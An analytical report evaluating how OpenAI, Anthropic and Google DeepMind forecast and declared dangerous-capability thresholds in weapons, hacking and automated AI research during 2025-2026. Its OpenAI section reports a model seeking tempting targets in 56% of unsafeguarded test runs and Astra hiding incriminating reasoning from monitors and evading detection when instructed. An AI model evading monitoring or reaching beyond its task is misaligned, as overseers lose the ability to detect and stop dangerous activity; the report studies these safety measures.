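On 7 August, before it had found that Astra was Critical, OpenAI began applying stricter controls to its own work. It moved testing into isolated environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and encrypted and guarded its weights more closely. It set up automatic monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, including during training, so staff could stop dangerous activity. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

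The pause shows that some of this work had been going on without the stronger protections. OpenAI has not said for how long, or when in training Astra reached the Critical level. A forecast made before training could have prevented the gap in protection.

The Hugging Face breach caused larger interruptions to training. OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to make its training systems more secure. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. Because OpenAI was responding to the breach and the test results at about the same time, it is difficult to say how much delay the Critical threshold alone caused.

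OpenAI announced the finding on 1 September, only once it had the safeguards ready. In the same post, it judged that they reduced the risk enough to release Astra, which it did on 3 September. The designation therefore caused almost no further delay. OpenAI had already accepted most of the burden in August, while it was still unsure, as a precautionary approach intends.

OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra's hacking abilities. In February, anyone logged in to an account could use GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking abilities by default, subject to monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's most advanced abilities initially went to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test where users tried to trick it into helping with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

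To check whether the model might act dangerously on its own, OpenAI built a test with tempting targets, based on the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. However, monitoring, one of the main safeguards for OpenAI's first Critical model, had become somewhat weaker. It depends partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and less often reveals incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI has not seen it do this without such instructions on a scale that changed the decision to release it.

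In late October, Help Net Security reported that another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had met the Critical threshold. Critical is the highest level, so OpenAI has no cyber threshold left to forecast unless it adds one in the framework rewrite it announced in August.

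## Anthropic's next weapons threshold: from CBRN-4 to CB-2

Anthropic had a second weapons threshold above CBRN-3, called CBRN-4, for models that could substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. In May 2025 Anthropic considered its models far from this threshold. In November it warned that it might soon be unable to show they were below it, and in February 2026 it replaced CBRN-4 with CB-2. As of October 2026 Anthropic had not found that any of its models had reached either threshold.

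### What Anthropic said about CBRN-4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, but it wrote that its models were "significantly far away" from the next one, CBRN-4. Opus 4 had done about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions about creative biology and on short computational biology tasks. Expert testers thought the model was unlikely to give specialists substantial help with novel weapons. Anthropic ran rule-out tests for ASL-4 again that August for Opus 4.1, an update to the model.

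Anthropic sounded less certain on 24 November 2025, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross CBRN-4 but called that conclusion "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like". It added that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime".

The result that worried Anthropic most came from a trial in which people with PhD-level training had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a hard-to-make virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude. Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift above 2 would be an important signal, as would an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, in the group with Claude.

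| Result for the group with the model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 40.3% | 49.8% | 66.8% | None set |
| Uplift over the internet-only group | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.97 | Above 2 |
| Average critical failures | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8 | Below 4.5 |

Opus 4.5 was just below the first line, an uplift of 2. Its uplift of 1.97 implies that the internet-only group averaged about 34%, so one more percentage point in the other group's average would have reached the line. The model had more room on critical failures. Anthropic also considered both lines highly conservative, since a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and writing a protocol is a poor guide to carrying it out in a laboratory.

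The trial also casts doubt on Anthropic's confidence in May that Opus 4 was far from CBRN-4. Opus 4 already had an uplift of 1.82, but Anthropic had not reported a trial of this kind when it made that claim. Uplift rose by only 8% from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. Critical failures fell by 31%, though participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic's change in tone therefore probably came partly from examining the question more closely, and only partly from a better model.

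The other tests gave a mixed picture:

- In bioinformatics, Opus 4.5 scored 73% on a set of questions where human experts had scored 62%. Anthropic saw this as an early signal and did not think it amounted to a significant acceleration of research.
- In computational biology, it passed the rule-out line on three of six tasks, the same three that earlier models had passed.
- On creative biology it scored 52%, up from 49% for the two previous models. Biologists with doctorates had scored 14% on some of the questions. Anthropic does not treat this test as a strong rule-out, because a series of small gains could hide the crossing of a threshold.
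- An outside biosecurity expert questioned the model for two days and found that, unlike its predecessors, it produced some credible ideas for enhanced biological threats. Anthropic called this a preliminary warning sign.

Anthropic was also uncertain because, by its own admission, it had a limited understanding of who the relevant actors were and which capabilities mattered to them. It interpreted the CBRN-4 threshold as raising a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one, and governments restrict information about such programmes. A company can hardly estimate how much a model would add to a programme without knowing what the programme lacks.

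### Harder to rule out, or likely to cross

Anthropic's November warning was about whether it could prove that a model was below the CBRN-4 threshold. As with CBRN-3, it was running out of tests that could show this, which can happen while models are still far below the threshold. If the main gap is in Anthropic's knowledge of state programmes, ruling out CBRN-4 could become impossible even if no model gets closer to it.

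In the same card, Anthropic repeated its reassurance from May that it judged current models to be "significantly far away" from CBRN-4. The wording is almost identical, so Anthropic may simply have carried it over. A company can believe that a model is far below a threshold and still lack the tests to show it, but the two claims give readers very different impressions of how soon the threshold might matter.

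The distinction between a model having the capability and Anthropic being unable to rule it out had limited practical importance, because the policy in force at the time put the burden of proof on Anthropic. A warning that ruling it out might become impossible therefore also meant that a future model might need ASL-4 safeguards, which were still undefined.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his blog post *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic was prioritising the preparations it needed for ASL-4 on CBRN. Anthropic had said, more cautiously, that it was investing in threat models, tests and safeguards that would help it "make more precise judgments" about CBRN-4.

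Even on the stronger reading, the warning does not count as a self-forecast, because Anthropic wrote only "may" and "soon" and named no model, unlike in its February forecast about ASL-3.

Anthropic released the next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.6, under ASL-3 in February 2026. Under its policy, this implied that Anthropic still placed the model below CBRN-4. In a policy update that month, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its separate threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult".

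### Version 3.0 of the policy

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, 92 days after the warning. The new version separated non-novel weapons from novel ones, and Anthropic later named the two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Both cover only chemical and biological weapons, so radiological and nuclear weapons no longer have a threshold of their own.

CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3. It still covers significant help to people with basic technical training, but the weapon must now have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The upper threshold, now CB-2, changed much more, and Anthropic reworded it again on 26 May.

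| | CBRN-4 (March 2025) | Novel weapons (February 2026) | CB-2 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | State programmes with moderate resources | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much help | Substantial: novel designs, much faster work or much lower technical barriers | Significant | Enough to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to deployment |
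| Harm | No minimum stated | Potentially far beyond COVID-19 | Potentially comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's planned response | ASL-4 safeguards | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more kinds of use | Same |

CB-2, as worded in May, is probably harder to reach than CBRN-4. A model that could stand in for a world-leading specialist would almost certainly be a great help to a second-tier state programme. But a model could also help such a programme by speeding up its work on known weapons, which would count towards CBRN-4 but not CB-2.

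The May rewording lowered the level of harm required, but a model now has to replace a scarce specialist, where "significantly help" had been enough before. Anthropic described this in its card for Opus 4.8 as a clarification without a change in substance, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic may always have had the specialist in mind. Still, replacing an expert team's most valuable member requires more than helping the team, so the same forecast could get a different result under the May text than under the February text.

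Anthropic dropped ASL-4 along with CBRN-4, and now uses the term ASL only for safeguards it already has. It found lists of controls for future levels too rigid, so it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk. For novel weapons, its recommendation to the industry probably means security at around SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the think tank RAND. Anthropic does not promise to meet that recommendation unilaterally.

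Version 3.0 also drops the old burden of proof. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes its models have crossed each threshold and whether its safeguards match the industry recommendation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report.

#### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause lasted through version 2.2, according to the research organisation GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The rewritten policy keeps a duty to delay in two situations:

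- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

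Anthropic currently decides whether a model is "highly capable" only by how much it could speed up AI research, so a model could reach CB-2 without triggering either duty. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any other situation, but it is no longer obliged to.

#### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic attributed the rewrite partly to a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, but the results were not strong evidence of either low or high risk. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave an ambiguous result, partly because more powerful models had come out before it ended. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that the case for action was weak when it was unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold.

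Anthropic also argued that it could not meet the higher levels alone. RAND says its top security level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic could have kept the policy's old structure by defining ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

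Some of the criticism predates the rewrite. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with releasing the previous model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5. In describing the zone of ambiguity, Anthropic largely concedes that the process was breaking down. Publishing more of its reasoning in Risk Reports makes that reasoning easier to criticise but does not provide the missing tests.

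The timing of the change is harder to defend, because a conditional commitment is supposed to hold when its condition is about to be met. In November Anthropic warned that it might soon be unable to rule out CBRN-4, and in February it removed the rule that would have imposed burdensome requirements in that case. Anthropic responds that it acknowledged the problem openly and changed the policy before reaching the higher levels. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of concealment, but it doesn't help anyone who had relied on the commitment. The change also weakens the company's future warnings, since readers now know that the consequences may change before the event.

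The old rule might also have forced Anthropic to stop work on a model that posed little extra risk, while less careful competitors went ahead, if its doubts came mostly from its ignorance of state programmes. But Anthropic could have addressed that problem by changing how it judges CBRN-4 while keeping the duty to pause.

### The models Anthropic has assessed since the rewrite

According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessments, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 and could save even experts a lot of time. Anthropic has since treated its main models as having reached CB-1, but has placed every one it assessed in detail below CB-2.

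The decision about Mythos 5 is the hardest to interpret. In its 9 June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Both statements can be true under the May wording, because a model can give a well-resourced team significant uplift without replacing a world-leading specialist. The team might use the model to plan faster, find obscure results and fix failed experiments, but still need the specialist for the step on which the weapon depends. The help might also be with known weapons, which do not count towards CB-2.

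They would have been harder to reconcile two weeks earlier. Until 26 May, the threshold covered models that could significantly help actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic's June description of Mythos 5 was very close to that. Under the old wording, Anthropic could have kept the model below the threshold only by arguing that the weapons were not novel or that their harm would not go far beyond COVID-19. The June statement alone does not show that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, but the rewording clearly made the decision easier.

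In July Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2 after judging that it posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5. It gave Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes the model's relative weakness on biological threats partly to a decision to avoid relevant training. If that is right, a developer can keep a model below a threshold by choosing what to train it on, and a forecast based on general progress can be wrong as a result.

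Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, which followed on 22 September, did not reach CB-2. But it estimated that Opus 5.5 was much better at the skills needed for new weapons than Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it rated no higher than Opus 5. It also gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards, which limit access to biology research abilities that people could use for good or harm. This brought its response closer to the one it had planned for novel weapons.

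Those safeguards resemble the plan in version 3.0, which extends protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use for models over the upper threshold. Anthropic did not call them CB-2 safeguards or say that it could not rule out CB-2, so adopting them does not count as precautionary activation. But Anthropic already has part of its planned response in place, so a later finding that a model has reached CB-2 might change less than the policy suggests.

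In October Anthropic also placed Claude Haiku 5.5 below CB-2, reasoning that much stronger models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, had not met the threshold either. In its summaries for Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic did not forecast that a later model would reach CB-2.

### Three ways to score the November warning

The warning is too weak to count as a self-forecast. It is still a useful test of the scoring rules, because whether it came true depends on which threshold a reader applies.

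| What the reader takes as the test | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches CBRN-4 | (e) Threshold redefined first | Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 after 92 days, before any model had settled the question |
| A model reaches CB-2, as the successor | (d) Still open | Anthropic has placed its models below CB-2, and the warning named no particular model |
| Anthropic becomes unable to rule out CBRN-4 | Unresolved | Anthropic stopped using CBRN-4 |

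The first row fits the rules best, because the change from CBRN-4 to CB-2 was more than a rewording. Helping a state programme catch up with its rivals is a different ability from replacing a leading specialist in designing a novel weapon, and the current policy has no level for the first ability. Treating CB-2 as the successor to CBRN-4 would keep the warning open indefinitely and test it against an ability Anthropic had not been talking about.

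The third row is closest to what Anthropic wrote. Anthropic's February remarks about the zone of ambiguity suggest a hit, but they concern biological risk in general and do not mention CBRN-4.

If the old policy had survived, Anthropic would probably have had to apply ASL-4 safeguards to Mythos 5 or hold it back. It had written that the model could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. State programmes are among the best-resourced actors, and CBRN-4 did not require the weapon to be novel, so Anthropic would have struggled to argue that the model was clearly below the threshold. Applying the safeguards would have been a precautionary activation, 197 days after the warning.

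## Forecasts about AI systems that speed up AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for models that can do AI research. The danger is that a company using its models to build better ones might progress faster than its staff can test and control the new models. Other dangerous abilities, such as hacking, would then arrive sooner.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that its threshold had been met, mainly because of what it expected from unreleased models. In August, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below High in this area, while working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

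### What the thresholds measure

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it had two thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold in Anthropic's current policy. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. That is much harder than replacing one junior researcher. (The newsletter lists a bot as second author, but the article quotes the policy and Anthropic's share filings directly.)

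The other way depends on the company's pace. Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in a single year, and three further conditions apply:

- The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
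- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. An engineer who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level if it helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, and the framework gives two signs of it. One is an agent that does research better than human scientists. The other is a generational improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

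OpenAI's Critical level requires progress in a fifth of the time, or five times the pace, while Anthropic's threshold requires twice the pace. If the baselines were similar, a company would meet Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's Critical level.

### Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the sabotage reports

Anthropic did not conclude that Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) or Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had reached AI R&D-4. But by February it was increasingly difficult for Anthropic to rule that level out, as had happened with the weapons threshold.

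One problem was that Anthropic's models were scoring near the maximum on the tests. This was true of all the tests of AI research in one of the company's system cards, according to a summary shared in *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Heavy users of Claude on Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them more productive, with a median estimate of about two times and an average of over three times.

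The summary's author suspected that these estimates were inflated. A commenter agreed, citing an earlier METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. Even if the estimates were right, they would not show that Anthropic as a whole was progressing twice as fast.

AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to have ASL-3 security and to write a case on the risks of models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, known as misaligned models. Anthropic started writing these cases early and called them sabotage risk reports. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR had reviewed the pilot version, and Anthropic wrote another for Opus 4.6. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security because of the weapons threshold, so it was doing most of what AI R&D-4 required, although it had not found that a model had reached AI R&D-4.

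This resembles a precautionary activation, but no self-forecast preceded it. Anthropic had said only that the level was hard to rule out.

### Why Claude could lead a quarter of the research below the threshold

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

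Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month and found that it did not cross the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. Opus 5.5 was also far from replacing the research staff. It scored 55.8% on a test made from real engineering problems that employees had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace the research staff would score 85%. METR's outside testing was consistent with this. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 a few weeks earlier.

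The index and the finding are compatible because the index measures who leads the work, while the threshold measures how fast the models improve. If the shares in the index corresponded to time, Claude did its 26% instantly, and all other work took as long as before, a project would take 74% of the old time, making research 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would also require the remaining work to go 1.48 times as fast (0.74 ÷ 0.5).

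That is possible, because employees also use Claude as an assistant on work it doesn't lead. So the 26% cannot show that Anthropic was below the threshold either. Benchmark scores also show faster progress only after a delay, because work that Claude led in August goes into models that come out later.

### How close Anthropic was to a doubling

Anthropic's published estimates of the speedup from AI stayed below a factor of two for most of 2026, but its private estimates were closer to two. The public version of its August risk report described the speedup as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this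 factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated that one set of figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

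METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, examining how much AI was speeding up its research. It looked at results from unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

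METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the current acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. With that share and METR's main estimate of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Anthropic's policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of a doubling, so an 80% share would be enough.

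The table shows how the estimates changed. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the figure for Opus 5.5.

| 2026 | Estimated acceleration | Anthropic's position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August risk report | Below 2 in public; just below 2 in private | Not crossed |
| September, Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Not crossed |
| October, Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 | Not crossed |
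| 5 November, METR | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Own analysis promised |
| 9 November, Mythos 5.2 | None given here | Not met by this model, but "uncertain" |
| 10 November, share filing | A doubling expected | Met |

The August report used leading indicators, while the later figures come from benchmark scores, so the numbers do not form a single trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models.

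METR's result also depends heavily on method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, but said progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress it made without much help from AI, and a faster baseline would lower the ratio. The benchmarks also contain mostly tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate how much the models improved at real research.

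Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls in October, employees who used the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not necessarily make the whole company faster. If Anthropic had relied on these polls, it would have had to declare a doubling months earlier.

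Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

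Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her colleagues' report. Based on the report and Anthropic's policy, it seemed to her that the company had already crossed the threshold. The confidence interval includes two but starts well below it, so it is consistent with the threshold having been crossed or not.

### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic announced its change of position in the paperwork for its stock market listing. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

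On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. It did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold. The next day it amended the filing again, in the document that set the price range for its shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic now said it had determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

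The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while the filing describes where Anthropic expects its research to go. Both can hold under the policy, which counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Counting expected doublings is sensible because if Anthropic waited for benchmark scores to confirm a doubling, AI would already have done the research that caused it, and safeguards might come too late.

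But this makes the threshold hard to use for scoring forecasts. For weapons and hacking, a company predicts that a model will cross a threshold and later announces whether one did. Here the prediction was enough to meet the threshold, so a developer could never be wrong if its prediction also counted as confirmation.

The statement of 10 November therefore counts as a self-forecast with outcome (d), still open. A later finding that the doubling has occurred, or that a model can replace the research staff, would change the outcome to (a). In it, Anthropic does not specify a model, a date, a probability or how much acceleration it expects. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish because of Anthropic's redactions, so the basis for the statement is largely private.

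The warning of 2 November does not count as a forecast, because "may imminently meet" expresses only a possibility and a company selling shares has a reason to list every serious risk. If it did count, its lead time would be eight days. It would still have shown little foresight, because Anthropic already had its private August estimates and METR had finished its 11 weeks of work.

### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

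OpenAI has been more specific about what it wants to build than about when it will cross its threshold. On 6 September 2026 it said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

On 6 August, a month before the announcement, OpenAI had placed its updated GPT-5.6 Sol below High in AI self-improvement. It did not rerun the self-improvement tests, because the model was about as capable as the July version, which it had already judged to be below High. It gave no estimate of how far below High the model was.

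The intern does not clearly contradict that finding. An intern that needs well-defined tasks sounds less capable than a strong mid-career engineer. But High depends on the effect on researchers, and a researcher running many interns at once might get as much help as from one good engineer. OpenAI may also have used a newer model than GPT-5.6 Sol. Reaching the goal shows that OpenAI's systems can do a certain kind of task, but not whether they have had the effect that High describes.

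Unlike a forecast, a product goal can also be set when the company has only a 30% chance of reaching it, because an ambitious target motivates staff and impresses investors. Missing the goal does not necessarily mean the company was wrong about what it expected. Product goals leave out the safety threshold too, so the company does not have to say which safeguards would apply.

Still, a goal with a date can imply a forecast if the company also says it expects to succeed. Daily Sabah reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had predicted recursive self-improvement by March 2028, while Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their successors with little human involvement, which is close to OpenAI's Critical level. The same article says OpenAI treats this as a goal. The Indian Express reports a more modest claim, that OpenAI is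 "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

Under the stronger version, OpenAI's models would reach the Critical threshold by the end of March 2028, less than 20 months after OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below High. They would presumably reach High earlier. Under the weaker version, an automated researcher that still worked under human direction might reach only High.

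This goal is in tension with OpenAI's own framework, under which fully automated AI research would oblige it to halt development until it had specified Critical-standard safeguards. If OpenAI expects to succeed by March 2028, it needs to specify those safeguards before then. OpenAI presents an automated researcher as an achievement, but if it had named the threshold, the need for safeguards by that date would be obvious.

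OpenAI's statements about the automated researcher do not count as self-forecasts, since they don't name a threshold. The decision is close, because the statements include a deadline, which OpenAI's forecasts about biology and hacking lacked, and an automated researcher that could work without people would be hard to place below the Critical threshold.

### The measures of November 2026

Meeting the threshold did not automatically require Anthropic to stop. In its policy, Anthropic says it plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It also plans to do more ambitious security research and systematically test whether its models are misaligned. As with weapons, the company does not commit to following the policy's stricter industry-wide recommendations on its own. In the 10 November filing, it said it was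 still evaluating what the finding implied.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced two more measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Business Standard reported that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

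The waiting period is only two weeks. Anthropic can keep using its older models in the meantime, so it loses just the new model's advantage over the previous one. METR identified three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. If all three had advanced the frontier, the rule would have kept each out of this research for two weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the period could become longer.

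The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence. Developers would need new safeguards before their systems crossed each limit. They might decide when a system could cross one by using tests and measures of how well people can monitor it. Altman and Brockman also wanted common standards, so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. These limits are still a proposal. As Business Standard describes it, the essay did not announce that any OpenAI model had reached High or Critical in AI self-improvement.

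By the start of December 2026, the statements about AI research stood as follows.

| Statement | Does it count as a self-forecast? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026: AI R&D-4 is increasingly difficult to rule out | No, it is about the limits of the tests | Not scored; the current research threshold no longer uses the entry-level researcher test |
| Anthropic, 2 November 2026: it "may imminently meet" the threshold | No, "may" does not mean likely | Not scored; Anthropic declared the threshold met eight days later |
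| Anthropic, 10 November 2026: the threshold is met because of expected progress | Yes | (d) Still open |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | No, it is a product goal | Not scored; OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September 2026 |
| OpenAI: an automated researcher by March 2028 | No, it names no threshold | Not scored; it would be (d) if counted |

Anthropic's new measures may make its forecast harder to judge. If a doubling never appears, the company may have overestimated its progress or succeeded in slowing down. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic had expected before it changed its plans, and Anthropic has not published that. A doubling despite the delays would strongly support the forecast. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

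## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, and developers that published no forecast

Google DeepMind built a kind of forecast into its testing rules, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their forecasts one at a time. It sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. In spring 2025, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyber attacks. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro later passed it too, but Google judged that none of the three had reached the critical level.

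### What an alert predicts

According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), if a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. This assumption holds only if progress is roughly continuous, so that models cannot go from below the alert threshold to the critical level between two rounds. Google also tests early when a model looks like an exceptional improvement.

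While its models are below the alert threshold, Google predicts that they will not cross the safety threshold. Once a model passes the alert threshold, Google withdraws that prediction but does not predict that the model will cross the safety threshold.

Suppose the critical level is 100 points on some scale and models gain at most 20 points between rounds. An alert set at 80 satisfies the rule. After a model scores 81, the next might score 101, but if progress slowed to 5 points a round, the next three models would still score below 100. An alert set at 50 would also satisfy the rule, and could stay on for years.

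Google's current framework uses the same logic. An alert means that a model "may" reach the critical level before the next full assessment, and Google can base an alert on expert opinion as well as test results. Its model cards give no numerical threshold for the cyber or weapons alerts, so outsiders learn that a model has crossed one only when Google announces it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cyber alert

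Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. When Google published a first version of the card on 16 April, it described a report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon". The 9 May version includes the results. The public therefore learned of the alert three to six weeks after the model launched.

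At that time, a model reached Google's critical level for cyber uplift if it made high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper than with the AI tools of 2024. Google's main test was a set of about 50 hacking challenges that covered gathering information, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Google graded each challenge as easy (suited to a college student), medium (a graduate student) or hard (an experienced professional).

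The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 8 easy challenges, 11 of the 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 hard ones. An updated version from May solved 5, 13 and 4, respectively. Google placed both versions below the critical level because they failed most of the hard challenges, which it considers representative of real attacks.

The scores were still above the alert threshold. Google wrote that it was "possible that subsequent revisions in the next few months could lead to" a model at the critical level. It said it was putting a response plan in place, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

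This warning gives a domain, a threshold and a rough deadline, which is more than OpenAI gave in its forecasts about biology and hacking. But "possible" does not mean likely, so the warning does not count as a self-forecast. If it did count, it would probably be a miss, because six months later Google placed its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, below the critical level.

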